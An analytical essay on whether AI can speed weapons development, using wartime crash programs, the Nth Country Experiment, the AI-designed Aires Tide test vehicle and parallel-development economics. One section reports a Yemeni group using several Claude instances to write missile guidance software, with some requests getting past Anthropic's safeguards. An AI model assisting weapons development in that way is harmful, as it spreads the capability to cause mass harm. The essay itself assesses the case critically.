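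The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a country that lacked a key idea. Its scientists learned of plutonium's value from spies in 1943, although an American journal had published a strong hint in a 1940 article on neptunium, the neighboring element. Soviet physicists had also published useful measurements of reactor materials that other countries seem to have overlooked. Software that checked every journal article for its relevance to a bomb would probably have caught both. The Soviet program might then have learned of plutonium's value up to three years earlier, but it might not have finished three years sooner, because in 1943 it had only a couple of tonnes of uranium and about 20 scientists. Its director estimated that uranium captured in Germany in 1945 brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

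### Ideas that waited for hardware

Of the five American crash programs, only the atomic bomb clearly depended on a newly discovered principle. The GBU-28 needed none. The P-80 depended on the jet engine, which the British engineer Frank Whittle had patented in 1930, eleven years before a British jet flew.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a German V-2, a weapon, became the first rocket to reach space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI uses these cases to show that people can work out future technologies on paper, though it admits to having picked successes. The cases also show how long a correct idea can go unused when nobody can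 build it.

But engineers sometimes lacked the idea even when they had the hardware. American, British and Soviet teams tried to separate uranium in centrifuges during the war and gave up. Small teams made the method work afterwards, using engineering techniques that already existed, and it became about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Ord thinks the American and Soviet teams committed too early to one design and then only adjusted the details. An AI that proposes many different layouts would help avoid that mistake. A working centrifuge by 1943 would have helped with the most expensive part of the program, so centrifuges may be a better case for AI than either plutonium or the memorandum. This is a counterfactual, though, and the teams would still have had to build and run prototypes to find out which layout worked.

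### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s the basic ideas behind nuclear weapons were public, and American officials wanted to know how much the remaining secrets mattered. To find out, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked a few newly trained physicists with no access to secret data to produce a credible bomb design. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967.

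David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the experiment, and Robert Selden joined in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 to take a regular job at the laboratory. The laboratory expected the experiment to last one year, but it lasted three and took about three person-years of work. The physicists used published literature and could ask for unclassified computing. Managers allowed them to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified documents, has published the records the government has released.

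A State Department notice announced that the group had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design", and James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told the physicists that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". He doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is much less sure, and notes that censors removed the passages that would settle the matter. In the surviving fragments of a critique, two Livermore reviewers report that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the group's numbers, and that the group's confidence in the result seemed unwarranted. Nothing released in the summary report shows that anyone except the designers trusted the design. Wellerstein adds that American and Soviet designers gained their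 confidence from a long record of test explosions. Frank's description of the work as "impressive" is a recollection from decades later and doesn't measure how good the design was. The experiment is good evidence that able people can get a long way on open sources, but it does little to show that they can be sure of the answer.

The cost estimates that survived censorship matter more than the verdict for judging what AI could have sped up. An appendix put the plant to make the nuclear material at $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The design took three people. If AI had done their three years of reading and calculating in a week, a country starting from nothing would still have had to wait for the plant.

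Unlike the wartime scientists, the group also knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published physics to draw on. AI gives its users published physics in a more convenient form, but even with AI, nobody would know that a weapon was possible if it had never been built.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge as well as written information. People carry tacit knowledge in their skills and judgment. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons laboratories stopped work and their staff retired without successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent and could not simply copy it.

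They presented much of the evidence in a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviets took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, also took longer. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told the two sociologists that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgment.

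The Soviet case is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks. The country had to create an entire nuclear industry after a devastating war, and producing the materials could account for most of the four years. Livermore's start is a better test, because the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis reports that its first two test devices failed. Its designers were deliberately trying something new, so the failures are better evidence about novel weapons than about copies, and they are relevant to anyone who hopes for frequent new generations of weapons.

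Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program but does not stop it. He estimates that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer takes about ten years, and says the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

AI might recover some of the tacit knowledge missing from written records. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Where people could have written something down but did not, AI can help capture it through interviews, shop-floor video and measurements from machines, provided that the people and machines are still there. Where they could not have written it down, AI may still be able to learn it from examples. Recognizing a face is a classic case of tacit knowledge,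 and software learned to do it from labeled photographs without anyone stating the rules. A model trained on a laboratory's old designs and test results might acquire some of a designer's judgment in the same way, and in much less than ten years.

An AI model would need to learn from a large record of attempts and outcomes, including failures. Only a few governments have such a record for nuclear weapons, and even theirs have gaps. In a 2009 audit, GAO found that trouble remaking Fogbank, a material for the W76 warhead, cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished weapon by a year. The auditors blamed sparse records from the 1980s and the departure of almost all the expert staff. The agency responsible denied that it had lost the knowledge, in answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. The Center argues elsewhere that bad planning was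 at least as much to blame. If the auditors are right, a model trained on the archive would have learned little about the process, and engineers would still have had to run it repeatedly and observe the results.

The record also can't teach a machine to weld or cast, though AI can coach the person who does it. Sometimes new equipment makes tacit knowledge unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy machines that engineers designed to work without those skills, so nobody had to recover them from documents.

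### What AI found in 2025

AI systems had begun to produce new results by 2025, and the time needed to confirm them varied by field. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs. One of its results was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. A computer can check such an arrangement in moments.

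Biology took longer. In the same month, the research organization FutureHouse reported that its system, Robin, had proposed an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analyzed the data, while people did the laboratory work on human cells. The results were promising but had not led to any patient taking the drug for that disease.

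In a test made public in February 2025, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching the same explanation and had confirmed it in experiments that were not yet public. The comparison overstates the system's speed advantage, because its input included an earlier paper by the group that contained much of the answer. The system could rank the right explanation first, but experiments were needed to show that it was right.

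These are 2025 results, and more capable systems have followed. Epoch AI's researchers consider it quite plausible that automating AI research would make the systems much better very quickly. They are less willing to assume that those systems could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years, and they complain that almost nobody has estimated how hard any particular technology would be to develop. Frisch and Peierls's calculation falls between the sphere problem and the drug, because a machine could have done the arithmetic in an instant, but the answer depended on properties of uranium-235 that somebody had to measure.

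## Design iteration and simulation

Once measurements have shown that a principle is sound, engineers can start on the design. They almost never get it right in one attempt, so they repeat four steps (requirement, candidate, analysis and correction). Computers have changed some of these steps far more than others.

### The design loop

A requirement specifies what the item must do, such as carry a given load or survive a given temperature, and how much it may cost. A candidate is a proposed design, anything from a sketch to a full set of drawings. In analysis, engineers predict how the candidate would behave and where it would miss the requirement. In correction, they change the candidate, or sometimes the requirement, and then analyze the candidate again.

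Fixing one design problem often creates another. Suppose a team is designing a small survey aircraft, and the tail is too heavy in the first layout. Moving the battery forward fixes the balance but puts the battery beside a hot motor. Insulation solves that but takes up the space the camera needs. With three parts, the team can resolve this in a morning. A military aircraft has many thousands of parts, and different departments are responsible for them, so when one drawing changes, it can take weeks to update the others.

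In 1943 engineers analyzed designs with slide rules, wind tunnels and metal samples that were loaded until they broke. Simulation has since replaced much of that work. An engineer gives a program the shape and materials of a candidate design, and the program calculates how air, heat and force would act on it. Simulation made analysis much cheaper decades ago, but people still drew the candidates, prepared the input for each simulation, read the output and decided what to change.

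Large language models are starting to do those jobs. *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of AI agents for conceptual design, knowledge-based design and digital prototyping. The agents are meant to be more robust than earlier systems of this kind and, unlike them, to explain their designs as a human designer would. At the US nuclear weapons laboratories, a team called MADA uses AI agents alongside physicists to design targets for fusion experiments. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, the project began in 2019, well before language models were good enough to do the job.

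All of this speeds up design iteration on a computer. That iteration is part of a slower loop in which people build the candidate, test it and bring back the results, at a pace that depends on parts, workshops and test ranges. A simulation contains only the physics and material data that people have put into it. Designers also depend on components made by other companies, which was Lockheed's main difficulty with the P-80.

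### The P-80

Lockheed completed the P-80 prototype in 143 days, which people still cite as a model of fast design. The table covers the aircraft until almost the end of the Second World War, in which it never saw combat.

| Date | Event | Months since go-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | Go-ahead | 0 |
| Mid-November 1943 | Prototype ready for its first engine run | 5 |
| 8 January 1944 | First flight | 7 |
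| 10 June 1944 | First flight of a redesigned version with a different engine | 12 |
| 13 September 1944 | First flight of a pre-production aircraft | 15 |
| Early 1945 | Two aircraft fly reconnaissance in Italy | about 20 |
| End of July 1945 | Lockheed has delivered 83 aircraft | 25 |

The prototype had to wait for its British engine, so a perfect airframe on the first day would have saved at most the two weeks between the engine's arrival and its first run.

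Simulation might have saved more time. Lockheed lost its first engine in November when the air ducts collapsed, and a strength calculation that is now routine might well have shown that they were too weak. With both time savings, the prototype could have flown in mid-November, about eight weeks sooner.

Engine supply then caused a longer delay. Allis-Chalmers, the American company that was supposed to build the British engine under license, fell behind, and General Electric had a more powerful engine on the way. Lockheed redesigned the aircraft around the new engine, making it larger and heavier, and had to repeat the whole design cycle. The new version flew five months after the first. AI could have shortened the drawing work, but General Electric had only begun running its engine in early 1944, so Lockheed might soon have been waiting for an engine again.

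Test flights took up much of the remaining time and revealed faults that nobody had found at the design stage. Milo Burcham, Lockheed's chief test pilot, died in a crash on 20 October 1944, and Richard Bong, the highest-scoring American ace, died in another on 6 August 1945. Fuel supply problems contributed to both crashes.

If AI and simulation had saved the eight weeks on the prototype and all five months on the redesign, which is a generous upper limit, Lockheed would have delivered its 83 aircraft around the end of 1944 instead of July 1945, a speedup of about 1.4. That might have been early enough for the last months of the war in Europe, if the factory and the pilots had kept up. The gain is larger than instant design would have brought to the atomic bomb, because the airframe was on the critical path for part of 1944.

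### Aires Tide

The nearest modern counterpart to Lockheed's prototype is Aires Tide, which American nuclear weapons laboratories designed with AI and made by 3D printing. The 11-foot cone is a flight test vehicle, not a weapon, and carries instruments that record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an article on the defense website War on the Rocks, gives the fullest account of the design process. Brandon Williams heads the agency, so he is describing, and promoting, his own organization's work.

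The agency wanted such a vehicle to make flight tests cheaper and easier to schedule. In these tests, the military launches a copy of a weapon, without its nuclear material, from a missile or an aircraft. According to Williams, each test vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million, and the laboratories have to fit into the armed services' crowded test schedule. He thinks a vehicle of their own could cut the cost of a flight test perhaps tenfold.

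The laboratories' engineers gave the specifications for the vehicle and its instruments to a commercial AI model running on classified computers, and the model produced thousands of candidate designs. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer that is among the world's fastest, narrowed them down. The engineers and the model then repeatedly refined the remaining designs. People made the final selection and checked it against the original requirements.

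Accounts differ on how much of the vehicle the AI designed. Williams says its principal designer was a machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* makes the narrower claim that AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including sensor placement, and helped the vehicle cope with heat and stress. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*, Livermore contributed AI-based optimization of the payload as well as modeling and simulation. Two Sandia managers told SIGNAL Media that getting AI into the mechanical design was groundbreaking.

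The work began in October 2025. The team printed a first prototype in carbon-fiber composite in January 2026, and also printed, assembled and tested smaller versions. The printer made the final version's fuselage from a nickel alloy, as seven nested pieces in a single run of less than six days, and workers then separated the pieces and assembled them into the cone. By March the laboratories had designed, built and tested several vehicles, work that Sandia National Laboratories says would normally take about two years. On 19 May a balloon released a half-scale version over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

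The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026) reports a larger speedup, crediting the method with a product "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Taking five months instead of the normal two years is only 4.8 times faster. A sevenfold speedup would require a normal time of 35 months or a project time of about three and a half months. The agency may have been comparing only the time to make the vehicle, since it refers to manufacturing, but the announcement includes no calculation.

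The answer also depends on when the count starts and ends. The next table compares four ways of counting the time with Sandia's two years. It assumes that installing the AI model took nine months, because Williams says an industry team spent "the better part of a year" loading it onto Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos.

| Counting from | Counting to | Time | Speedup against 24 months |
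|---|---|---|---|
| Start of design, October 2025 | Vehicles built and tested, March 2026 | 5 months | 4.8 |
| Start of design, October 2025 | Half-scale balloon drop, May 2026 | about 7 months | 3.4 |
| Start of installing the model | Vehicles built and tested, March 2026 | about 14 months | 1.7 |
| Start of installing the model | Half-scale balloon drop, May 2026 | about 16 months | 1.5 |

The last two rows understate what the method can do, because the laboratories can use the model for other work and would not need to install it again for a second vehicle. But AI companies now release new models every few months. If each one takes most of a year to install on a classified machine, weapons designers will usually be working with an old one.

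The second row gives a fairer figure than the first if flight counts as part of the job. Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, but the balloon drops came two months after that. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports two successful drops from 32,000 feet in May. Sandia says the 19 May drop was half-scale, and the agency gives no size for the vehicle in the other. A fall from a balloon is also far gentler than reentry from a missile's flight, so the drops did not show whether Aires Tide could do its intended job. The full-size vehicle went on display on the National Mall in Washington from 25 June.

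Sandia created Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not for production. A team building a demonstrator can stop when it works once. The usual two years might include qualification work and a wait for a place on the military's test schedule, both of which this team could skip. If so, some of the time saved came from a lower standard and a shorter queue rather than from AI.

No one can separate AI's contribution from the printer's, either. Sandia says that printing all the pieces at once saved significant time and money. Printing took about 4 percent of the five months, and neither Sandia nor the agency has published a breakdown of the rest. Without a comparison project in which the same team used the same printer and ordinary design software, the five-month result is good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence for AI design in particular.

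Aires Tide also began before the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. The agency calls the project the first tangible demonstration of Genesis, but President Trump launched the initiative by executive order on 24 November 2025, when the designers had already been at work for weeks. The laboratories therefore had much of what they needed, including the model on Venado, before Genesis existed.

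Williams makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the exact speedup. He says AI and 3D printing get around two old constraints on advanced weapons, a shortage of talented engineers and high production costs. His example is Tallboy, a heavy British bomb of the Second World War that was laborious to make and, in his view, depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. Aires Tide didn't depend on one such engineer, but it did need many experienced engineers at three laboratories to write the specifications and judge the results. A test vehicle is also much easier to design than a new kind of weapon, and Williams himself says thermonuclear warheads take years to develop because of their "unforgiving engineering requirements".

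### Bearings and a warship's electrical systems

Chinese engineers have reported much larger speedups on much smaller design tasks. ChatBearing, a system from Chongqing University, designs rolling bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction. The university's researchers described it in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defense engineering journal, and the *South China Morning Post* reported on it on 27 May 2026. Observatorio Global UDLAP, from a Mexican university, summarized the newspaper's report in *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*. According to that summary, ChatBearing cuts design time from several hours to under three minutes and reduces the bearings' total weight.

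The system combines a language model with calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearing records. It carries out the complete design loop for one standard part, working out the loads, selecting a bearing, predicting how long it will last and correcting its own errors. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines and on electric car drivetrains, none of which is a new weapon.

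Suppose a military vehicle needs 100 such bearings and an engineer spends four hours on each. ChatBearing would save 400 hours, which is ten weeks' work for one engineer but only one week for a team of ten. The program might not finish even a week sooner, because bearing designers mostly work at the same time as everybody else. The larger benefit could come late in a project, when a change elsewhere alters the loads and an engineer could use the system to choose all the bearings again in an afternoon.

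The result therefore falls far short of the headline about weapons development going massively faster. Observatorio Global UDLAP adds that many of the experiments remain exploratory and that China's classified networks have no connection to the internet, so most current language models cannot access sensitive weapons work. Los Alamos solved the same access problem by spending most of a year on installation, and China could presumably do the same.

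In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team at the China Ship Design and Research Center had used AI to design a warship's electrical systems in one day, a job that would take human designers 300 days with the best computer tools. Asia Times, relaying the report, says the system checked its work against a database of Chinese ship designs from past decades. Luo Wei, a senior engineer at the center, claimed 100 percent accuracy over 400 tasks. According to the same report, the AI made mistakes and worked under human guidance. Both can be true if people caught the mistakes before accuracy was measured, but then the one-day figure may leave out some of the time they spent.

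It isn't clear whether the 300 days are calendar days or the working days of several people added together. Even if they are calendar days, the electrical layout is only one part of a ship. In a hypothetical program that takes six years from the start of design to delivery, with all 300 days on the critical path, doing the work in one day would make the program about 1.16 times faster. The saving would come mainly on the first ship of a class, since the yard builds later ones from largely the same drawings. According to the report, the military funded the team's project because design, rather than shipyard capacity, was the main obstacle to building warships faster. If so, the gain would be largest for a navy that keeps introducing new classes. But a system that checks its work against past ships will probably help less with a ship that does not resemble them.

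News reports have also overstated how much of the design loop AI performs. In March 2022, Asia Times reported that China had developed AI that could independently design hypersonic weapons. The researchers themselves claimed that their software could identify most of the shock waves in wind tunnel images, which arrive by the thousand every second and would be too tedious for people to examine. This speeds up analysis after a test, but someone still has to propose the next shape and test it in the wind tunnel.

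### Missile software in Yemen

The clearest case of AI use in a weapons project outside a government laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to develop guidance software for missiles. The group's three programs were a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a family of missile variants.

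According to Anthropic, the group used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Together, the copies covered the candidate, analysis and correction steps for software, including simulated flights. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

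The group then test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were using Claude again to try to find out why. In a large program, going from a test to a correction can involve weeks of meetings. But to learn whether a correction worked, the group would have had to launch another rocket and take new measurements. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working device.

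Anthropic says less about the hardware. In summarizing the report's four weapons development cases, including this one, it says the people involved used Claude to build and refine software for hardware they already had and understood. If so, Claude sped up the part of the project that is easiest to do on a computer, for people who had solved at least some of the other problems. Anthropic also says it had limited visibility into the overall program. It could see what the group typed into Claude but not its workshops, so the program may have included parts that Anthropic doesn't mention.

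No published evidence shows that anyone outside Anthropic has checked this account. The company has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and perhaps also that its models are capable. The failed test and the gaps in its safeguards are easier to believe because they make neither the group nor the company look good.

In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier told readers to expect more cases like this one because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people. A reader, Clive Robinson, replied that students in university rocket clubs write comparable flight software without AI. He offered no evidence about this group's software, and flying a student rocket is easier than guiding a missile. But his objection bears on how much time Claude saved. Claude may have saved the group some months if it could have hired a few competent programmers; otherwise,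 Claude may have made the difference between having guidance software and having none. Anthropic published no estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group. By then the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so it can continue at least part of the design loop. Anthropic also reports that its newer models are making consistent progress on weapons development tasks in its own tests, all of which take place in simulation.

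## Exploring many options at once

Design iteration corrects one candidate after another. When nobody knows which approach will work, a crash program can pay for several at once, so that a failure costs money but little time. Suppose each option has a chance q of working, and the options succeed or fail independently. All n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one works is

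1 − (1 − q)^n

If four options each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent. Trying them one after another gives the same chance, but if each takes a year, the program may need four years instead of one. Each additional option adds less, so doubling the number to eight raises the chance only to 94 percent.

### Nelson's argument for parallel development

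In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) asked how many rival projects the US Air Force should run. He argued that developers should run rivals side by side through the early, cheap steps, then drop the weaker ones once tests show which they are. This is most worthwhile when the technical advance is large, when nobody can tell which alternative is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. He published the argument in an economics journal in 1961.

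*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last row of the table adds a case Nelson did not consider, in which the designer knows beforehand which design is good.

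| Prototypes built | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost (million dollars) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 64% | 88 | 51 |
| 3 | 78% | 91 | 46 |
| 4 | 87% | 96 | 44 |
| 1, known to be good | 100% | 60 | 40 |

Building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one. Each prototype beyond the second saves time but adds to the cost. Three is the best number if the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month sooner, and four or five if it would pay $5 million.

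Perfect foresight would save 18 months in a program that builds one prototype, but only about four months in a program that builds four prototypes. Because a crash program already builds several prototypes, a very good AI adviser could save it relatively little time but would save it a lot of money.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs in turn and abandoning each one that proves poor. With up to three tries, this costs $80 million on average, less than any of the parallel strategies, but takes 66 months. Trying designs in turn becomes more attractive when the team learns something about the next design from each failure. AI could also make it more attractive if it turned a failed test into a revised design within days.

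Nelson's argument works only if early tests separate good designs from bad ones. He called his model too crude for reliable numbers, but his RAND colleague Burton Klein gave some evidence in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), from about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study alone, while full development could cost more than $150 million. In eight missile programs, forecasts of the completion date improved fairly steadily as work progressed.

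These samples are small, and an early test doesn't settle everything. In ten of the twelve radar programs that Klein's group examined, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

### Rival routes to bomb material

In May 1942 the leaders of the American bomb program had four methods for making nuclear material, according to the Department of Energy (2010). Gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and the electromagnetic method would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and reactors would make plutonium. The leaders could not tell which method was most promising, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production.

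The American atomic bomb program dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because the trial machines kept breaking down. In December, Bush sent the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). He told them he had hoped to narrow the methods of producing bomb material to one, or at most two, within six months, but three remained and he did not think it safe to drop another.

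The next table sets his estimates beside what Brookings reports the plants had cost by the end of 1945.

| Route | Estimate, December 1942 (million dollars) | Cost to end of 1945 (million dollars) | Contribution by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 150 | 512 | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Electromagnetic | 10, for a small plant | 478 | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
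| Reactors | 100 | 390 | Plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | not in the plan | 16 | Slightly enriched uranium for the other two uranium plants |
| Centrifuge | research only | no separate figure | None |

Part of the overrun exists because the estimates covered only construction, while the Brookings figures also include the cost of running the plants. Most of the electromagnetic plant's growth was deliberate. Groves doubled its size after Los Alamos warned in mid-1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously thought.

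None of the uranium plants worked as planned. The electromagnetic plant was built without a pilot plant, and Groves had to shut down its first production unit in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant still lacked a usable version of its central component, and Groves had already reduced its role to supplying partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

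In 1942 Bush and Conant passed over thermal diffusion because they judged it would take too long, but it later helped the bomb project. The Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the project, kept funding the method because it was interested in atomic power for submarines. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about the Navy's work in late April 1944. Groves then ordered a plant about twenty times the size of the Navy's and gave the contractor ninety days from 27 September to get it running.

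According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, uranium in 1945 went first through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, and last the electromagnetic plant. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, worked out a feed schedule to get the most from the three plants together, according to Atomic Archive. Figures that Wellerstein recovered show that the rate at which enriched uranium reached Los Alamos roughly tripled between May and August 1945. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* cites an estimate that thermal diffusion made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available a week earlier. Thermal diffusion cost $16 million, about as much as the whole project spent in a week of 1944.

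The formula for parallel options leaves out the benefit of combining them, because it assumes that one success is enough and makes the other options worthless. In 1945 the uranium came from three plants, none of which could have supplied a bomb by August on its own. The project succeeded by combining these rival plants, which it could do only because it had kept them all going.

The uranium plants insured the project against failure of the plutonium bomb, whose implosion design was unproven until the test of 16 July. They took more than half of the project's money, and in hindsight they brought forward the first bombing by only three days. Choosing a single route in 1942 would also have been dangerous, because the experts might well have chosen badly. A review committee that November ranked gaseous diffusion first, and another committee had considered putting all its money on the electromagnetic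 method until Conant talked it out of the idea.

### Atlas and Titan

The Air Force hedged in the same way when it developed its first intercontinental ballistic missiles. Convair got the contract for Atlas in January 1955. That October the Air Force hired another company, Martin, to develop Titan, partly in case Atlas failed. It hired second suppliers for major subsystems as well. North American Aviation made the engines for Atlas and Aerojet-General made them for Titan, while General Electric and Avco each developed a nose cone. Titan needed its own factory, near Denver, and its own test stands and launch pads.

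Atlas first flew in June 1957 and went on alert in the fall of 1959. Titan, the second missile, became operational in 1962, so developing it did not speed up the first deployment. Titan would have mattered if Atlas had failed, and the first two Atlas flights did end with the missiles destroyed. If the Air Force had waited for those failures before hiring Martin to build Titan, the program would have started at least 20 months later.

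Backup subsystems were probably better value, because a part designed for one missile could be used in another. Klein found that only three of 24 weapon projects kept the engine their planners had first chosen. He joked that a missile could be defined, after the fact, as a system made mainly from components developed for other missiles. Backups were also much cheaper for some subsystems than for others. Early tests of a guidance system cost little compared with its full development, whereas early tests of a large solid-fuel engine cost a lot.

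Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile program, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Speed can save money, because a slow project has to pay its staff and overheads for longer, and in Nelson's example two prototypes cost less than one. But the quickest approach is unlikely to be the cheapest when a program builds a second missile factory.

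### Many designs on paper, two in metal

AI makes it very easy to generate design options. The Aires Tide test vehicle began with thousands of candidate designs. But a missile must be built before it can replace one that explodes on the launch pad. Each option that is built needs its own parts, tooling and place in the test schedule, and each option for producing bomb material needed its own plant.

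Developers have long narrowed their options before building. DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and chose five for further experiments. In the programs that led to the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the Pentagon supported several designs on paper and then paid for two competing full-scale prototypes.

Suppose a program can build only two designs, and 30 percent of the designs it can think of would work. If it picks two at random, the chance that at least one works is about 51 percent, whether it chooses from ten designs or ten thousand. Easily generating more designs helps only if the program can tell the good ones from the bad ones before building them.

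A simulation can do part of that. Suppose 30 of 100 designs would work, and the simulation passes 90 percent of those and wrongly passes 20 percent of the rest. Then 27 good designs and 14 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 66 percent chance of working. Building two of them gives an 88 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 76 percent for building four unscreened designs, so even this imperfect simulation helps more than doubling the number of test slots. But screening 10,000 designs instead of 100 would not improve those odds, because 66 percent of the designs that pass would still be good. To benefit from the extra designs, the program would need a simulation that can also rank the ones that pass.

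The gain is much smaller when good designs are rare, as they may be for a new weapon generation. If one design in a hundred would work, only nine of every 207 designs that pass the same simulation are good. Building two of them gives an 8.5 percent chance that at least one works. Raising that chance to 50 percent would require the simulation to wrongly pass only about 2 percent of bad designs instead of 20. For such weapons, better physics and material data would help more than a longer list of candidates.

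### Designs that fail together

All these calculations assume that designs fail independently. But designs from one AI model, checked by one simulation code, may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the code gets an important property wrong, in which case every design fails. If the code is right, each design independently has a 60 percent chance of working. Any single design then has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of four works is 49 percent, not the 76 percent that the formula for independent designs gives. With a hundred designs, the chance is still no more than 50 percent, while the formula gives nearly 100 percent.

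Scherer gives the same warning about human organizations, which tend to favor certain technical approaches. According to Ord, the wartime centrifuge teams did this, and a flaw in their basic design would have made every variant fail.

Research on language models gives some reason to expect this problem with AI. Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river or that time is a weaver. Writing metaphors is very different from engineering, and a designer can instruct a model to vary its proposals or use a search program that rewards variety. A study of errors is more relevant. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models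 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so adding a second model may not provide a very independent check. Neither paper tested weapon designs or simulation codes.

Shared errors are also a reason to build designs one at a time. In the example with the doubtful code, a failure of the first design lowers the second's chance of success from 30 percent to 17 percent, because it makes it more likely that the code is wrong. A team that has not yet built the second design can correct the code and have AI produce new candidates before it uses its second slot.

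If the schedule requires building two designs at once, the second should often have a different origin from the first, even if it is less promising. Two designs from the doubtful code give a 42 percent chance of at least one success. Replacing one of them with an unrelated design that has only a 20 percent chance of working raises the chance of at least one success to 44 percent.

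## Materials

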